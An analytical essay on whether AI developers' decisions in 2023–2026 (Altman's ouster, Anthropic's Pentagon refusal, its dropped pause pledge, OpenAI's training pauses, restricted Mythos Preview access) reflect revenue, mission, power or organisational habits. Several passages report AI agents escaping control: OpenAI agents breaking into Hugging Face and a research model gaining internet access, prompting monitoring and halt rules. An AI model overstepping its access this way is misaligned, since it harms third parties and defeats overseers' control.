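The same error is possible in AI testing. If each of the 80-odd occasions on which OpenAI lost control of AI agents had carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the company would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one, and its staff might reasonably have felt that they had the problem under control. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff thought this way. The best evidence that they did would be a series of internal reviews in which they classified similar incidents as less and less serious. If the reviews instead showed that staff recognised a serious danger but decided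 to continue because delay was expensive, money would be the better explanation.

NASA's experience also suggests that such habits are hard to break. In 2003 falling foam damaged the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, and seven more people died. Vaughan served on the staff of the investigation, whose findings were similar to hers.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back less than five days later. Much of what outsiders know comes from the *Musk v. Altman* trial in 2026. The witnesses had reasons to present events in their own favour. The former directors were defending their decision, and Murati and Sutskever had both founded companies that compete with OpenAI.

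Complaints had been building for at least a year. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, testified that the directors had "voiced extreme concern" that nobody had told them about the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Murati said that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. Sutskever says he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

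The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo that relied heavily on screenshots from Murati. In it he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", as Ortutay and O'Brien report. Sutskever alleged, for example, that Altman had misled Murati about whether a model called GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review, but later admitted that he knew about this only second-hand. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

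On 16 November four of the six directors (Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. The next day they announced only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company within hours. McCauley testified that directors then heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)).

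Microsoft had received no warning of Altman's dismissal. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that it was "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Within 24 hours Microsoft had reportedly done the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI's remaining executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and threatened to quit if they did neither, as *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts.

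Murati was among those executives, although she had supplied much of the evidence. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. They also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which at first expressed "excitement", according to Sutskever in Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

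By Monday morning Sutskever had changed sides and signed a letter in which employees threatened to join Altman at Microsoft unless the board resigned. More than 750 people eventually signed it, and Murati's name came first. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced Altman's return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers, whom Fortune (2023) described as more investor-friendly. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat (Metz, 2023).

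### Money, belief and loyalty

One simple explanation of the revolt is money. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Heeter and Clark report in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, perhaps more. Divided equally among 750 people, that would be about $1.3 million each. According to The Information, by Saturday three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen on the same terms, if at all. That night the sale looked safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman back.

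Microsoft also had money at stake. GeekWire reports that in January 2023 the company had projected a $92 billion return on its cumulative $13 billion investment. The employees' threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they could leave without losing their income. Salesforce, another software company, offered to match their pay and shares. After the dismissal, Nadella objected to two possible directors because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, though he said OpenAI could have ignored him.

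Money doesn't explain why the directors dismissed Altman. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo owned no shares in OpenAI. Sutskever did, and by the trial his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He still voted for the dismissal, and later said under oath that he had not worried about losing his shares that weekend. A director who cared mainly about the value of his shares would at least have waited a month for the share sale. Money also doesn't easily explain Altman's return, since he held no shares and believed he could have made "a ton of money" at Microsoft (Courthouse News).

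Belief better explains what the directors did. The nonprofit's board owed its duty to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that the company would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. The talks with Anthropic also fit this explanation, because OpenAI's charter had promised to help a careful rival under some conditions. Most of the complaints were about honesty and management, and Murati called hers "completely management related", but directors can hardly protect a mission if the chief executive misinforms them.

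Almost everyone else appealed to the mission too. The employees wrote in their letter that the dismissal had "undermined our mission and company", and Altman said he returned because he "cared about the mission and the people" (California Insider). Belief in the mission alone therefore can't explain who took which side, or why the directors gave so few reasons when a fuller account might have won over employees who shared their concerns.

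Internal politics explains these gaps fairly well. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but needed executives who would defend the decision. They planned in secret so that he could not stop them, which also kept them from building support among the staff or with Microsoft. Publishing their evidence might have exposed Murati as a source. Altman and Brockman already had the loyalty of many employees and spent the weekend strengthening it. Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the directors' inexperience and thought they had received poor legal advice. He said he changed sides because he had put his life into OpenAI and "didn't want it to be destroyed". He was describing attachment to the organisation, which differs from wanting its shares to rise or agreeing with its charter.

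Politics doesn't explain why Microsoft was willing to hire hundreds of people at once, or why the new board suited investors so well. It is also hard to separate employees' loyalty to Altman from their concern for the share price. Researchers could normally compare employees who had shares to sell with those who didn't, but nearly everyone signed the letter, so the two groups barely differ. The order in which people signed might be more informative. If recent recruits with nothing to sell signed as early as long-serving staff, the pending sale would look less important.

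### Whether these explanations fit everything

Critics object that organisational explanations can fit any outcome, because an observer who knows the result can choose among routines, culture and politics to explain it. If Altman had not returned to OpenAI, one could have said that employees respected the board's authority or that his rivals had outmanoeuvred him. Economists would add that competition should eliminate companies that quarrel or copy blindly. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* reported that the crisis did lead companies that had built entirely on GPT-4 to look for a second supplier, and that Anthropic was ready for them.

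The penalty was small, however. The share sale went ahead, and within a year investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, almost twice as much as before the crisis. A firm can survive such mistakes if it has what Cyert and March called organisational slack, meaning resources beyond what it must pay to keep its coalition together. A supermarket that keeps three cents of each dollar of sales can't afford a routine that wastes five, but a developer whose sales are multiplying and whose investors keep offering money can afford it for years.

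Slack answers the point about competition, but it makes the other problem worse, because a company with money to spare could do almost anything. Organisational explanations therefore need to predict behaviour that profit-seeking would not produce. For example, the theory of targets predicts that a company that just misses its goal will change much more than one that just meets it, even though their profits barely differ. To check this, researchers would need to know a developer's internal goals, but the public learned of OpenAI's $100 million target only because Musk sued.

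## Costly decisions that test the explanations

Outsiders rarely see a developer's internal targets, so they mostly have to judge it by what it does in public. A profitable launch tells them little, because it fits every explanation. How informative a decision is depends on a ratio:

odds after = odds before × *P*(*d* | mission) / *P*(*d* | revenue).

Here *P*(*d* | mission) is the chance that a company led by its mission would make decision *d*, and *P*(*d* | revenue) is the chance that a company led by revenue would. Suppose a reader starts with even odds between the two explanations, and thinks a mission-led company would refuse a certain contract 80 per cent of the time and a revenue-led company 20 per cent. A refusal then moves the odds to four to one in favour of the mission. If both companies would refuse equally often, a refusal doesn't change the odds.

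Costly decisions are the strongest evidence for judging between the explanations, but the cost that matters is the one foreseen at the time. Daniel Kokotajlo's decision counts as costly because he expected to lose his shares, even though he ultimately kept them. A company that expected to profit but lost money has shown only that it miscalculated.

To test the explanations against each decision, we need to know what the company knew, what it could expect to lose, what each explanation predicted, what happened, and whether anyone could have foreseen the gains that followed. The money-centred explanation also needs a fixed time horizon, because almost any act can prove profitable over a long enough period. In the four cases below, "revenue" means sales in the year after the decision, and the company's long-run value counts as a separate explanation.

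### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic had worked with the American military since June 2024, but its contracts with the Pentagon had never included two uses of its model Claude: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. By February 2026 the Pentagon was insisting that AI companies allow "any lawful use". Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published on 26 February. He wrote that officials had threatened to remove Claude from their systems, label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to give up the two limits. Anthropic therefore knew the likely penalties when it decided.

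The next day Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced the designation and went beyond the threat. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*, he ordered military contractors and their partners to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, and gave the company six months to hand over its work to another provider. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon became public within hours.

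The contract itself was a small loss, worth $200 million according to *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon* (Minevich, 2026). Anthropic's executives gave the courts larger figures in March, as reported in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The head of public-sector sales expected the company to immediately lose more than $150 million a year in revenue tied to the Pentagon. That was about 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at roughly $14 billion a year according to Particle News. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, thought the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", after allowing for customers who would interpret the ban broadly.

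The executives were trying to persuade a judge that the company would suffer, so they had a strong incentive to give high figures. But some of the details they gave are specific enough to check, such as that one financial technology customer halved a $10 million contract and that more than 100 business customers wrote to ask what the dispute meant for them.

Anthropic also faced a small chance of ruin. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon, so Hegseth's order, read literally, would have cut Anthropic off from its main suppliers of computing power. Fortune (2026) reports that most legal experts thought the law did not support such a broad ban, and Anthropic told its customers the same.

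Suppose that on 26 February Anthropic saw an even chance that refusing the terms would lead to a designation costing it $3 billion. Its expected loss from refusing was then $1.5 billion, more than a tenth of a year's sales. Accepting the terms would probably have driven away few customers. The explanation based on next year's revenue therefore predicted that Anthropic would sign, while the mission explanation predicted that it would refuse. Long-run value was consistent with either choice, since Anthropic might have feared losing safety-minded staff if it signed. The pursuit of power was also consistent with either, because a company can gain influence by obliging a government or by defying it. The organisational explanation weakly predicted a refusal, because refusing meant keeping the terms that Anthropic already had.

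Anthropic's conduct after 27 February is better evidence than its refusal, because by then the government had carried out its threat and Anthropic could still have backed down. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. It was conciliatory about nearly everything else. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post and offered the military Anthropic's models at nominal cost during the handover. Anthropic evidently wanted the business back but would not give up the two limits to get it.

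The limit on surveillance is better evidence of belief than the limit on weapons. Amodei argued that mass surveillance violates democratic values even where it is legal. His main argument about weapons was that today's models are too unreliable, and a company that cared only about money might also refuse to let an unreliable product control weapons. He also said that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for defence.

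The government had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The appeals court concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of Anthropic's statements about safety. If so, Anthropic could have avoided the whole penalty by signing. If the California judge was right, it could have avoided part of it by refusing quietly, as a company worried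 about revenue might have done.

The courts have not settled how far Anthropic had tried to influence the military. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation, but Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports government evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. The appeals court asked only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable. If the government's account is true, the power explanation becomes somewhat more plausible.

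Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

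The damage from the exclusion is hard to see in Anthropic's sales. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. According to the Romanian report *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (Adevărul), Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions in lost business. If the figure was $3 billion, Anthropic lost about 8 per cent of the revenue it would otherwise have had. The loss may have been smaller, because customers wanted more computing power than Anthropic could supply, so others could use the capacity that a defence contractor gave up.

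Anthropic's relations with the government remained a risk. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer until the department relented (Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*). Anthropic told investors about the restrictions alongside the Pentagon dispute, but that doesn't show that one led to the other. The prospectus also warned of "political backlash" over the company's views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

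By November Anthropic could boast of the refusal. At the stock-market listing Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026)). The dispute may have won it customers and recruits, but staking billions on that in February would have been reckless. The argument from early 2026 that developers maximise their own power included one outcome that would count in Anthropic's favour, which was that the partnership ended at great cost and Anthropic survived at the frontier. Anthropic did survive, and the cost was great measured by what it risked in February but moderate measured by its accounts in November.

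### The promise to pause

Two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required. It committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put a level's safeguards in place before reaching that level. Version 3.0, effective on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now offers recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provisions for outside review.

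Anthropic argued that one developer pausing while careless rivals carried on "could result in a world that is less safe", because the rivals would then set the pace (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for. Semafor quotes a board member who did not want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

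The race models support part of this argument, since in the five-firm example rivals barely respond when one firm holds back. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in September 2023. One thing that had changed was the cost of keeping it. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, and by February 2026 its sales were running at more than 300 times that rate. Nobody could know in February what a pause would cost, but quarterly revenue rose by $6.9 billion between the first quarter and the second. A pause that lost even part of that growth would have cost Anthropic far more than it could have expected in 2023.

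Only the revenue and power explanations clearly predicted that Anthropic would drop the promise, because a company seeking either would do so before the promise became binding. A company led by its mission might also drop it if it believed that pausing would only hand the lead to someone worse. The decision could also fit an organisational explanation, in which the promise had been eroding for some time, with the exception for reckless rivals that Anthropic added in October 2024 as evidence. The decision is a poor test because none of the explanations ruled it out.

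Anthropic's position on pausing is more informative when compared with its decision two days later. It had argued that a pause was pointless if rivals carried on, yet it refused the Pentagon when a rival was ready to make the sale. The two are consistent with a mission explanation if Anthropic distinguishes between doing harm itself and failing to prevent others from doing it, as many people do in ordinary life. Alternatively, Anthropic may accept large losses for its principles but not the loss of its place at the frontier. That resembles the argument from early 2026 about power, although its author had expected Anthropic either to give in to the Pentagon or to be destroyed.

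TIME reported that under the new policy Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. That condition gives critics something to check, because The Irish Times credits Anthropic with overtaking OpenAI during 2026. A company can restrain itself without promising to, as Anthropic did when it delayed training a model over security concerns, but outsiders then have no rule to judge its conduct by.

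Critics returned to the broken promise on 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares. In a public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, they accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the Center counted more than 1,000 names by 24 November. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely to have all had the same complaint.

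A company that presents itself as careful could have foreseen this sort of criticism, which makes the decision slightly harder to explain by money. Investors did not seem to care, judging by what they paid for the shares. Internal documents would be a much better test than either fact. Six weeks after rewriting its policy, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that must already have existed in some form in February. The timing would be hard to defend if staff had concluded that the old rules would require a pause for the model, but if they had concluded that the model would pass, Anthropic had no immediate financial reason to change the rules.

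### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026, four weeks after it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

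According to Fortune (2026), a rule introduced at the same time requires monitoring software to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must stop the training run or test. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he hoped the whole industry would slow down (Kahn 2026, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

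The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Together the pauses lasted about 25 days. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, an increase of about $2 billion a week. If the pauses delayed all of that growth by 25 days, OpenAI would lose roughly $3.6 billion in revenue over the following six months. The real cost was probably much lower, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models and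 released a new one on 22 September, two days into the second pause.

A company interested only in money could have accepted that cost. If another break-in would cut OpenAI's July valuation of about $868 billion by 10 per cent, making a break-in about 4 percentage points less likely would justify the pauses financially, even at the highest estimate of their cost. OpenAI also faced questions from a group of states in August and could expect lawsuits. However, no regulator had ordered it to stop, and Anthropic kept going.

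OpenAI had commercial reasons both to pause and to keep going. It wanted to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before Anthropic's listing took up investors' attention, and slower progress would not have helped. But investors would have liked a second scandal like the Hugging Face one even less. If OpenAI was protecting its long-run value, we would therefore expect a short pause after a public scandal, ending in time for the next funding round. A mission explanation also predicts a pause, though perhaps a longer one. The strict power explanation predicts no pause, because pausing directly delays more capable models.

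The second pause is the better test because its trigger seems to have been less serious. In August OpenAI was responding to a widely known attack on another company. In September it stopped evaluations as well as training because, by its own account, a model had gained limited internet access. If its staff had been sliding into what Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, they would have tolerated the smaller incident because they had survived the larger one.

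That could mean that OpenAI's leaders had become more worried, or that staff followed the August rules as a routine and stopped work without anyone weighing the cost of each day. Either would be good news, but only the routine is likely to last through a change of leaders. A log of alerts would help distinguish the two explanations. If small incidents led to pauses only while journalists and attorneys general were asking questions, legal pressure would be the more convincing explanation.

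### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Instead, it gave access to about fifty organisations that build or protect important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, through a programme called Project Glasswing. They received up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay five times the price of Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

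Anthropic said it withheld the model from general release because the model was dangerous. Sceptics suggested that the company might have lacked the computing power to serve such an expensive model to everyone, or might have found that withholding it was good advertising. All three reasons could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| | Danger | Scarce computing power | Publicity |
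| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets access first | those who can repair the flaws | those who pay most | famous names |
| What they pay | little or nothing, if they need help | a high price | whatever attracts attention |
| When access widens | when safeguards or repairs are ready | when new chips arrive | while interest is high |

The danger was real. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic therefore didn't invent the danger to attract attention, though it could still have welcomed the attention. Four months later, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model for a similar reason, according to TechSpot. OpenAI had different finances and a strong reason to outdo Anthropic, so its decision supports the view that the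 companies acted because of the danger, unless OpenAI was copying successful marketing.

Computing power was also scarce. Particle News reports that customer demand strained Anthropic's supply in the spring. The company made its long-term agreement with Amazon in April, and between May and October it signed or amended contracts to spend up to $120.5 billion on chips from Musk's company (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). By June customers were using the newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic was offering powerful new models more widely at about the time new capacity was arriving. It may also have needed those months to build safeguards, so the timing does not show whether Anthropic was responding to danger or to scarcity.

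The free use is more helpful for testing the explanations. A company that was short of chips and wanted revenue would have sold all access to Mythos Preview to the highest bidder, but Anthropic gave some away to people who maintain software. The high price after the free allowance is more consistent with a chip shortage, although a large model also costs more to run.

The shortage of chips also makes the restriction weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives than it seemed in April, when people compared it with an ordinary launch to millions of users. If Anthropic's chips were already busy serving paying customers, it gave up only the difference between what those customers paid and what others would have paid for Mythos Preview. If the chips had been idle, it would have given up the whole price.

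The head start seems to have achieved less than Anthropic hoped. In figures published by Infosecurity Magazine in November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, about 4 per cent, with 4,866 more reported to the people responsible for the software. But finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them, and the disappointing result does not show that Anthropic was insincere in April.

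### The four cases side by side

In the table below, "right" means the explanation predicted the decision, "wrong" means it predicted the opposite, and "either" means it was compatible with both.

| Explanation | Refusing the Pentagon | Dropping the promise to pause | OpenAI's pauses | Restricting Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue over the next year | wrong | right | probably wrong | wrong, unless chips were short |
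| Long-run value of the company | either | either | right | either |
| Mission | right | either | right | right |
| Power | either | right | wrong | either |
| Organisation | right, but weakly | either | right about September | either |

The explanation based on next year's revenue has the worst record, but it was also the easiest to prove wrong, because it made a definite prediction in every case. The explanation based on the company's long-run value is never wrong, mainly because it fits either decision in three of the four cases, so those cases don't support it. The mission explanation has the best record, but it would look less impressive if its defenders had to say beforehand whether the mission required Anthropic to keep its promise to pause.

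The four cases are also a biased sample. People argued about all of them in public, all date from 2026, and three concern Anthropic. Companies are more likely to publicise a decision that gave up revenue for safety than one that did the opposite. Suppose a developer faces 20 choices between safety and revenue, chooses safety in four and publicises those four, while only one of the others leaks. An observer would see the developer choose safety in four of five decisions, when it actually did so in four of 20.

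Even a random sample of four decisions would be weak evidence of how often a company chooses safety. If it had chosen safety in all four, its true rate could still be as low as 47 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level (0.47 to the fourth power is about 0.05). With 50 randomly chosen decisions, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, and wider in practice because decisions by the same leaders in the same week are hardly independent.

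Researchers would have to list the decisions before looking at how they turned out. Revisions of safety frameworks are a good start, because companies publish and date them. Anthropic lists eight versions of its framework between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026. One group of researchers could judge whether each change tightened or loosened the rules without knowing its date. A second group, not told what the company did, could estimate how much keeping the old rule would have cost it at the time.

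Launch decisions would be more revealing but much harder to study. The sample would need every request by a safety team for more time, including refused requests that never leaked, and the revenue that managers expected to lose by agreeing. It would also need the contracts that companies signed without a dispute, since a list of famous refusals leaves out developers that accepted a customer's terms. Developers hold most of these records. Embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed could collect them as the decisions are made, before anyone knows which decisions will make the company look good.
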